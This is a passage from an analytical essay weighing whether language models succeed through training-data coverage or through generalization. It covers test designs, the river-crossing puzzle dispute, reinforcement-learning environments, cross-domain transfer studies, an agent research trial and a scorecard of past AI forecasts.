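Predicting failures in advance is the best protection against empty explanations, but a later explanation can also be informative if independent evidence supports it. Howard explained the compiler after Anthropic had published the code, but anyone can check that the code contains LLVM's own names for concepts. In his private conversations, the only evidence that the topic was missing from the training data is the failure itself.

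### The same charge against claims of reasoning

Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, makes a similar charge against the other side. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a statement is scientific only if evidence could disprove it. Mossel argues that recent claims about models reasoning like people or discovering new science don't meet this standard, for four reasons:

- **Novelty.** Nobody outside the company can search the training data, so nobody can confirm that a finding is new. Even with access, a search could miss the finding if the data states it in other words or another language.
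- **Changing models.** Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment.
- **Missing transcripts.** Without the full record of prompts, readers can't tell how much of a discovery came from the scientists. One conversation may not be enough, because many models carry summaries over from earlier ones.
- **Missing failures and comparisons.** Researchers are less likely to report failed attempts, and they don't show what the same people could have done with the same resources but without AI.

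Mossel proposes that anyone who makes such a claim should publish the training algorithm, the training data with an effective search tool, the resulting model and the full transcript. If the claim is that AI made a team more efficient, the report should also list who worked on the project, how much effort they put in and which main resources they used.

These are good reasons to distrust many announcements, but they don't show that the claims can't be refuted. "The training data did not contain this proof" is a definite statement that the developer could check. Outsiders can sometimes refute a claim without seeing the training data, as they did with the claim about GPT-5 and ten Erdős problems.

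Even someone with all the training data couldn't refute the coverage view without a rule for what counts as similar. Olmo 3's data is public, as Mossel's rules require, but the researchers who searched it had to decide for themselves whether a problem about sums in a list was a duplicate of one about strings of 0s and 1s, because a search tool doesn't make that decision.

The proposed rules don't explicitly require researchers to publish failed attempts or a comparison without AI, although Mossel criticizes the lack of both. *FrontierMath Erdős* partly addresses this by fixing its 68 problems in advance and counting the failures, but it tests closed models whose training data outsiders can't search. Few leading commercial models could meet all of Mossel's rules. It might be more realistic for developers to let an outside auditor search their training data without making it public.

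### Rating the tasks first

A made-up example shows why it matters whether coverage is rated before or after a test. Suppose a model solves six of ten tasks, and someone then decides which tasks the training data covered. An advocate of coverage can attribute the six successes to similar training tasks and the four failures to a lack of them, while an advocate of generalization can attribute the successes to general ability and the failures to poor prompts. Both could have explained three successes or nine in the same way, so the result favours neither explanation.

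Now suppose that people from both sides first agree that all ten tasks are absent from the training data. The coverage view predicts that the model will solve each with a probability of 20 percent, and the generalization view predicts 70 percent. Each success is then 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely under generalization, and each failure is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times as likely. For six successes and four failures, this gives

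$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.2}\right)^6 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.8}\right)^4 \approx 36$$

The result favours generalization over coverage by about 36 to 1. Someone who had thought coverage ten times as likely as generalization should now consider generalization 3.6 times as likely as coverage. Four successes would instead have favoured coverage by 2.4 to 1, and two by about 209 to 1.

The calculation assumes that the ratings are right. If raters overlooked similar material for some tasks, both views should predict a high success rate on those tasks, say 90 percent. The coverage view then predicts more successes overall, and six successes out of ten are weaker evidence against it.

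| Share of "absent" tasks that the data really covered | Success rate predicted by coverage | Success rate predicted by generalization | Odds for generalization after six successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 70% | 36 to 1 |
| 10% | 27% | 72% | 7.8 to 1 |
| 20% | 34% | 74% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 1.1 to 1 |

With three mistaken ratings in ten, the experiment shows almost nothing. More tasks help if the error rate is known. At an error rate of 20 percent, 60 successes in 100 tasks would favour generalization by about 12,000 to 1, if the tasks are independent. But if the error rate is unknown, an advocate of coverage can say that four out of every seven ratings were wrong, and the coverage view then predicts a success rate of exactly 60 percent.

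An error rate that high is plausible. The search of Olmo 3's data found semantic duplicates for 76 percent of the CodeForces problems, using a loose definition of a duplicate, and few people would have guessed this from reading the problems. Raters therefore need to search the data, or at least a large sample of similar data, and write down beforehand how similar a text must be to count as a match.

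### The river-crossing dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily researchers can infer a gap in the training data from a model's failure. The team tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In one puzzle, several pairs, each an actor and their agent, have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones.

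Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. The first version of "The Illusion of Thinking" says this likely suggests that river-crossing examples with more than two pairs "are scarce on the web", so models may not have seen or memorized many of them.

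Critics pointed out that some of the larger puzzles have no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a three-person boat can carry at most five pairs across, while a boat for four or more can carry any number. Apple's researchers had used a three-person boat for six or more pairs and counted the models' failures on those puzzles. The critics repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles.

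The criticism is correct about the larger puzzles, but it doesn't affect the claim about scarce examples. That claim rests on the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved with a two-person boat. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs and replied that most models already fail at three.

The problem with the claim about scarcity is that the researchers inferred it from the failure. The claim is also doubtful, because the puzzle with three pairs has the same structure as the "jealous husbands" problem, which has appeared in puzzle collections for centuries. In that problem, three couples cross a river in a boat for two, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is present. The shortest solution to both puzzles takes 11 trips. An advocate of coverage could reply that the version with actors and agents is rare. If that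 explains the failure, the same model should do much better when the prompt describes husbands and wives, which would have been easy to test.

The puzzles also differ in difficulty, and the number of moves is a poor measure of it. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi follows a simple repeating pattern. In the river crossing, the solver has to check who is with whom on both banks after every trip and sometimes has to bring people back. The revised paper suggests that models may have limited ability to check such constraints while planning. The experiment therefore can't show whether the failure comes from a lack of examples or from weak reasoning.

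The paper's Tower of Hanoi results are harder to explain by coverage. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, although the researchers think standard solutions are probably in the training data. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came at around move 40. The models can't have failed because they lacked access to the method. An advocate of coverage would have to say that the data lacks long, correct lists of moves, and should say so before seeing how models do on the next puzzle.

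### Removing a kind of task

Retraining gives the most direct evidence, because the experimenters know what they have removed. The CLIP experiments did this with images that resembled the test and then with whole styles of picture. For text, a test of the train problem could use models trained on different versions of the same collection:

1. The full collection.
2. The collection without problems about two things meeting.
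3. The collection without any problems about motion.
4. The collection without any text that divides a quantity by a rate.

The experimenters would need to replace any text they removed with other text, so that each model gets the same amount of training. Otherwise a model could score lower because it had less data. They would then test all the models on new problems about meeting trains.

If success depends on practice with the same kind of problem, the score should fall sharply in the second model. If it falls only in the fourth, the earlier models must have learned the method from other topics, such as shared typing work. That would count against the practice claim but not the assembly claim, because the data would still contain the necessary division. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether they can learn the method from less similar material.

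Researchers could test the coverage explanation on a small model with public training data, but only developers can test it on the largest models. A bad result for a small model would also be weak evidence about a large one, which may generalize further.

### Comparing tasks of equal difficulty

A test that takes less compute compares an already trained model's scores on pairs of tasks that are equally difficult but differ in how rare they are in the training data, such as chess and "chmess". Difficulty has to be measured separately, for example by how well people do on the tasks. If the experimenters choose the pairs based on the model's scores, they are again explaining results after the fact.

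Shojaee and colleagues describe something close to such a comparison for AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 exam, which suggests that the newer one was no harder, but models did worse on it. Contamination is a reasonable explanation, since the older problems had been on the web for longer. But different students take the exam each year, and each year's set has only 30 problems. The comparison is also evidence only about the item claim, because the 2025 problems were new but resembled those from earlier years.

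Researchers can also alter the same problem in different ways. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares surface changes, which rename things in advanced mathematics problems, with deeper "kernel" rewrites. Models failed on far more of the problems they had been able to solve after kernel rewrites than after surface changes. This suggests that the models depended less on familiar names than on other features of the problem. But the kernel rewrites could also have made the problems harder, so the researchers tested that explanation separately, as any test of this sort requires.

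Small changes to familiar tasks may test the coverage explanation better than famous unsolved problems. Another commenter on the Howard interview suggested looking for tasks just outside the training distribution, and mentioned work by Melanie Mitchell and collaborators on letter puzzles with an altered alphabet. People can do these puzzles too, so their difficulty can be measured. However, the harness, meaning the software around the models, has to stay the same. A commenter who had built a private test of unfamiliar tasks reported that nearly all the differences in performance came from the harness.

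Wrong answers can also be informative. Howard says in the interview that when he asks a model to design something people haven't designed many times before, it produces a design that superficially resembles what he wants. This predicts that a model's wrong answers will fit a similar, more familiar problem. If most of its wrong answers to the problem about one train chasing another were "two hours", the correct answer when the trains travel toward each other, that would be good evidence that the model was misapplying a template. It wouldn't show that models differ from people, since people made the same kind of mistake on Luchins's water-measuring puzzles.

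### Training only on old text

Another way to rule out practice is to train a model only on text from before a certain year and test it on something invented later. There were no programming languages in 1930, so text from before then can't contain any Python. Experimenters could put a short manual and a few examples in the prompt and ask for small programs. They could also test the model on games or branches of mathematics from later decades.

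Success would be strong evidence against the practice claim. It would not settle the assembly claim, because texts from before 1930 contain recipes, arithmetic procedures and formal logic, all of which might help with programming. If the test were a later scientific discovery, historians would have to establish which of the necessary ideas were already in print.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because there is much less text from before 1930 than on today's web, and a model trained on less text is weaker at most things. A fair comparison would require training a second model of the same size on the same amount of modern text, without any code. If both models fail to learn Python from the prompt, the small amount of data is probably the reason. If only the pre-1930 model fails, something else in modern writing must have helped the other one, which would help show how far coverage extends.

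The training texts also have to be dated correctly. A 1920 book may reach the training set in a 1990 edition with a new introduction, and a scanned newspaper may carry the wrong year. The experimenters could check for leaks by asking the model about later events. Developers also have to avoid modern conversations when they train the model to follow instructions, because these may bring back the knowledge they removed.

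### Versions that risk being wrong

Whether the coverage view can be tested depends on the version. Willison (2023) published a quotation from Howard that is more specific than his later remarks. In it, Howard says that the models of the time failed "terribly" at graph-colouring and stacking problems unless something similar was in their training. These problems require trying something and going back if it doesn't work. The claim is testable because anyone can generate new problems of these kinds, but any success could be attributed to similar training tasks unless someone specified beforehand what counts as similar.

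| Version of the coverage view | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models need to have seen the test item or a rewording of it | Success after researchers remove every rewording and retrain |
| Models need practice on many problems of the same kind | Success by a model retrained without that kind of problem |
| At equal difficulty, rarity hurts models more than people | Models and people losing a similar share of their performance on rare tasks |
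| Models apply the nearest familiar solution to unfamiliar problems | Wrong answers that rarely match the familiar solution |
| Every success recombines something in the training data | Nothing, unless advocates say which recombinations would not count |

The generalization view can also be made untestable. Its advocates can keep claiming that models can generalize after any number of failures if they blame each one on the prompt, the harness or missing context. To test the view, they have to choose the tasks and the harness in advance and state how often they expect the model to succeed.

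The last version in the table may be true, but it gives no reason to expect a model to succeed at one new task and fail at another.

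## What each view predicts, and how past predictions fared

The coverage view and the generalization view also lead to different predictions about where AI will improve next and how much new data it will need.

| Question | If coverage dominates | If generalization dominates | What both allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do models improve? | In fields that get new data | Also in fields that get none | Fast progress in heavily trained fields such as coding |
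| What does training in one field do for others? | Little, unless they share tasks | A lot | Some improvement in closely related fields |
| How much data does a new field need? | About as much as earlier fields did | Less and less | Rising total spending on data |
| How do models do on rare work? | Much worse than on equally difficult common work | Almost as well | A small lag |
| What happens when the work changes? | Models fail until developers retrain them | Models adjust from instructions and a few examples | More mistakes at first |

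Suppose the first field takes 1,000 training tasks to reach some standard. If every later field takes as many, 100 fields take 100,000. If each takes 10 percent fewer than the one before, because the model reuses what it has learned, all 100 together take only about 10,000:

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{100}}{1 - 0.9} \approx 10{,}000$$

Outsiders can't see this rate. They see reports of total spending, which could rise in either case.

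In *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet gave an example of models doing worse on rare tasks. A Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Chollet said that the models of the time could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples on the web, but failed at nine, although a larger shift makes the problem no harder. A developer who noticed this could generate examples with all 25 shifts and train a model on them.

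### Training on every common task

If developers can close one gap this way, they might close most of the gaps that matter commercially. Patel raised this with Chollet, asking why anyone should insist on tasks outside the distribution if a model with everything in distribution can do everything people can.

Developers are already working on this with *reinforcement-learning environments*. Each is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program, with tasks and a usually automatic grader. The model attempts each task many times during training. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in January 2026, drew on interviews and messages from 18 people at AI developers and environment companies. They reported that mathematics and coding came first, but that office work, such as updating customer records, had become a major area of growth.

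Most prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. They also cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or 500 to 5,000 for each of 1,000 occupations. The environments themselves cost extra, from about $20,000 for a copy of a simple website to about $300,000 for a close copy of a product like Slack.

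However, money alone can't bring every task into distribution. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, because no attempt scores better than the others. Several of the people interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent before training. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts has a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 6 percent for a model that succeeds on 0.1 percent. Developers therefore need either a model that can already do a new task occasionally or worked examples from people, so even this strategy depends on some generalization.

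It also depends on whether someone can grade the work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such bottlenecks will slow rapid progress but probably won't stop it from accelerating.

Chollet replied to Patel that the world keeps changing, so nobody can train a model on everything it will encounter. He granted that memorization can automate almost anything "as long as it's a static distribution", potentially including many jobs. But he distinguished interpolating between past cases from handling a case that differs from all of them. For example, he expected a self-driving car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area to fail in London, where people drive on the left.

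Patel answered that Gemini 1.5, a Google model, could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers when given a grammar book and a dictionary, even though the language was not in its pretraining data. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data and reused it. If templates from other languages are enough for a new one, existing templates may also be enough for many other changes. Whether a model with broad training data can handle changes in the world therefore depends on how different they are from past changes and how quickly developers can retrain it. A new tax form resembles old ones and could be added within weeks, but a new branch of science may not resemble any training data that developers can commission.

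### What spending on environments shows

By the end of 2025, Patel had moved closer to Chollet's position. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he argues that what developers buy shows what they expect of their models. He reasons that training models beforehand to use web browsers and spreadsheets is pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

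Patel illustrates this with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. He argues that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and its staff do many such small tasks, so building a training procedure for each would take more work than it saved. In his view, people are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a few explanations.

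Patel considers two replies. The first is that developers only need to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then invent a better way to learn. He answers that such a researcher doesn't need to practise making slides for consultants, and that a system without a child's ability to learn is unlikely to discover how to build a system that has it. The second is that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but says most jobs require too much knowledge of a particular company to be taught this way.

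A few weeks earlier, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are an even more extreme version of the first. He suspects that researchers unintentionally base their training environments on the benchmarks they want models to do well on. That would explain why a model that excels at difficult tests can introduce a new bug when asked to fix one, and then bring the first one back.

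Sutskever has trained such models, but he supports the practice claim with an analogy, not measurements. The spending Patel cites shows that developers don't expect their current models to learn like people, which few would dispute, but it doesn't show that each environment teaches only its own tasks. An environment that also improves other skills is worth more to a developer, so good transfer could increase spending. The purchases are also small compared with the cost of computation. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

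*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reaches a similar view from experience in the field. It claims that much of the recent progress credited to better algorithms came from better data. Its exceptions include reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which it says also depends heavily on the datasets. If this is right, progress has followed the supply of data, as the coverage view predicts. But the data could also be better because models generalize further from it.

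### Transfer between fields after reinforcement learning

Experiments that train a model in one field and test it in others bear more directly on the dispute. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared more than 20 reasoning models with public parameters. Most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little in other fields. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, in two ways. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while the version trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. So the training method matters as well as the data, which an account based only on data coverage wouldn't predict.

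Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 tasks with checkable answers in six fields. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after reinforcement learning in other fields, but to improve at logic, simulation and reading tables, they needed training in the field itself. The researchers link this difference to pretraining, where the first three fields are common and the other three are rare. If that explanation is right, both views are partly correct, because gains do spread to other fields, but mainly to those that pretraining has already covered.

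These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and all their tasks had answers that a program could check. There is little public evidence from 2026 about the largest models. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities. Claude Opus 5 improved much more on ARC-AGI-3 than on a private set of puzzle games, which suggests that gains transfer only partly, even between similar tests.

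*A Bear Case*, a forecast from March 2025, makes the stronger prediction that reinforcement learning "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Testing this prediction requires tasks that have no automatic grader.

### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested such work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper concerned the personas of language models, and the other how a model for tabular data could detect changes in that data. The answers weren't on the web, so the agents couldn't have memorized them. The researchers who wrote the two papers set the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

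The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, graphics processors, full internet access and $3,000 for model use. They did all the engineering themselves, including debugging rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and typesetting complete papers. But the reviewers gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' logs show that their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early approaches. The problems began when the agents tested these ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, got weak results, and gave up the most ambitious ones within about ten hours. In the persona project, the agent had planned up to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. An AI reviewer provided by the researchers rejected every draft and identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded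 by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

To check whether the harness or the model had caused the earlier failure, the researchers repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The model used real data with a natural shift, an improvement, but it exhausted its budget in just over two days and again made no novel contribution.

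The results fit the coverage view's predictions fairly well. The agents were good at programming, which developers have trained models on intensively and which tests can grade. Deciding when to abandon an approach is much harder to grade. The web contains a huge number of research papers, but they rarely record failed attempts, so training data may show what good research looks like without showing how people get there. The pattern also agrees with the forecast in *A Bear Case*, especially when considered alongside the open mathematical problems that models have solved with automatic proof checking.

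But the difficulty of the tasks could explain the results as well as training-data coverage does. Research judgement is hard for people too, and the study had no comparison group of human researchers given six days on the same questions. Some failures seem to come from lost information. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration and page limits early on but later ignored them, and a software bug forced 14 restarts in one project and five in the other. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement, or had become stuck on an early conclusion.

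The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The study covers only two questions, so it gives a detailed example of how agents fail but not a reliable failure rate.

Twelve of the collaborators made predictions before the runs. Their median estimate was a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak accept, and 10 of the 12 expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about the engineering were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix.

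### How dated forecasts turned out

Older forecasts have had more time to be proved wrong. The table includes older forecasts from people who doubted that models generalize and from people who expected rapid progress.

| Forecast | Made in | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet: a language model probably won't reach 80% on ARC within a year | June 2024 | An early o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024, using a great deal of computation | Mostly wrong |
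| *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*: 75% chance that models keep improving on Blocksworld and ARC | June 2024 | They did | Right |
| *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*: 10% chance that a language model alone reaches 85% on ARC before a hybrid system | June 2024 | It happened if o3 counts as a language model alone | Disputed |
| *A Bear Case*: FrontierMath will mostly likely fall by the end of 2025 | March 2025 | Its hardest tier fell in September 2026 | Too early |
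| *A Bear Case*: GPT-5 will be a smaller step than GPT-4.5 was | March 2025 | GPT-5 was far better at planning | Mostly wrong |
| *A Bear Case*: reinforcement learning won't generalize beyond easily checked fields | March 2025 | Mixed and limited evidence | Undecided |
| Many developers: AutoGPT and similar software will produce effective agents | 2023 | Disappointing by mid-2024 | Wrong for those systems |
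| Dario Amodei of Anthropic: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | Not reached in that time | Wrong |

Chollet had only said that he was "pretty skeptical", and he allowed that it might happen. He added that a high score would still reflect memorization if developers had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had trained the early o3 on about 300 puzzles, three quarters of the public training set. OpenAI didn't disclose what else it had used, so it is unclear whether his exception applies. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower, at 53 percent in its medium setting. To his credit, Chollet revised his view of o3 as soon as he saw the results.

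*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is easier to score because it gives probabilities. It also put a 60 percent chance on GPT-5's generation reaching 85 percent on ARC with the help of simple software, and 75 percent on the generation after that. Later models passed that mark, if GPT-5.6 counts as part of GPT-5's generation. The Brier score for these four forecasts is the average squared gap between each probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The post scores 0.07, which is good, if o3 was a hybrid system, and 0.27, slightly worse than a coin toss, if o3 was a language model alone. Which score applies is unclear because OpenAI has never fully described how o3 works.

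The post also gave a 65 percent chance that the current approach would become capable of original AI research, but its author admitted the forecast was too vague to settle. For now, the study by Kirgis and colleagues is evidence against the forecast. Four months after publishing the post, the author wrote that o1-preview's results on disguised planning problems should move people significantly towards believing in general reasoning.

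*A Bear Case*, the sceptical forecast, was too optimistic about AI's progress on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved about 40 percent of the first three tiers and 15 percent of the fourth. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the fourth tier. *A Bear Case* had also said that the benchmark might instead last for years. Its two scenarios together covered almost every outcome, but neither matched what happened.

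The same essay predicted that GPT-5 would bring at most subtle improvements. GPT-5's gain on planning tasks was much larger, although it came largely from reasoning training, which the essay discussed separately. The essay also predicted that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or selective. That was true of the October 2025 reports about ten Erdős problems, but not of reports about the proofs of open problems that software checked in 2026.

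Amodei's forecast had not come true even at his own company by the date he named. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80 percent in May 2026, more than a year after he made the forecast. The miss is better evidence about the speed of progress than about generalization, because code is one of the fields with the most training data. A failed 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is more relevant. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose work involves more than classifying images. Patel makes the same argument about the biologist's slides.

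Sceptics have made equally confident mistakes. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* says that as late as 2020, some researchers held that no pure language model would ever correctly complete "Three plus five equals". It adds that its author knew of nobody who had predicted that models trained mostly on English could translate.

Two bold forecasts can't be judged yet. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and Chollet told Patel that there would be more software engineers in 2029 than in 2024. Chollet could be right even if models generalize well, because cheaper programming may lead companies to commission much more software.
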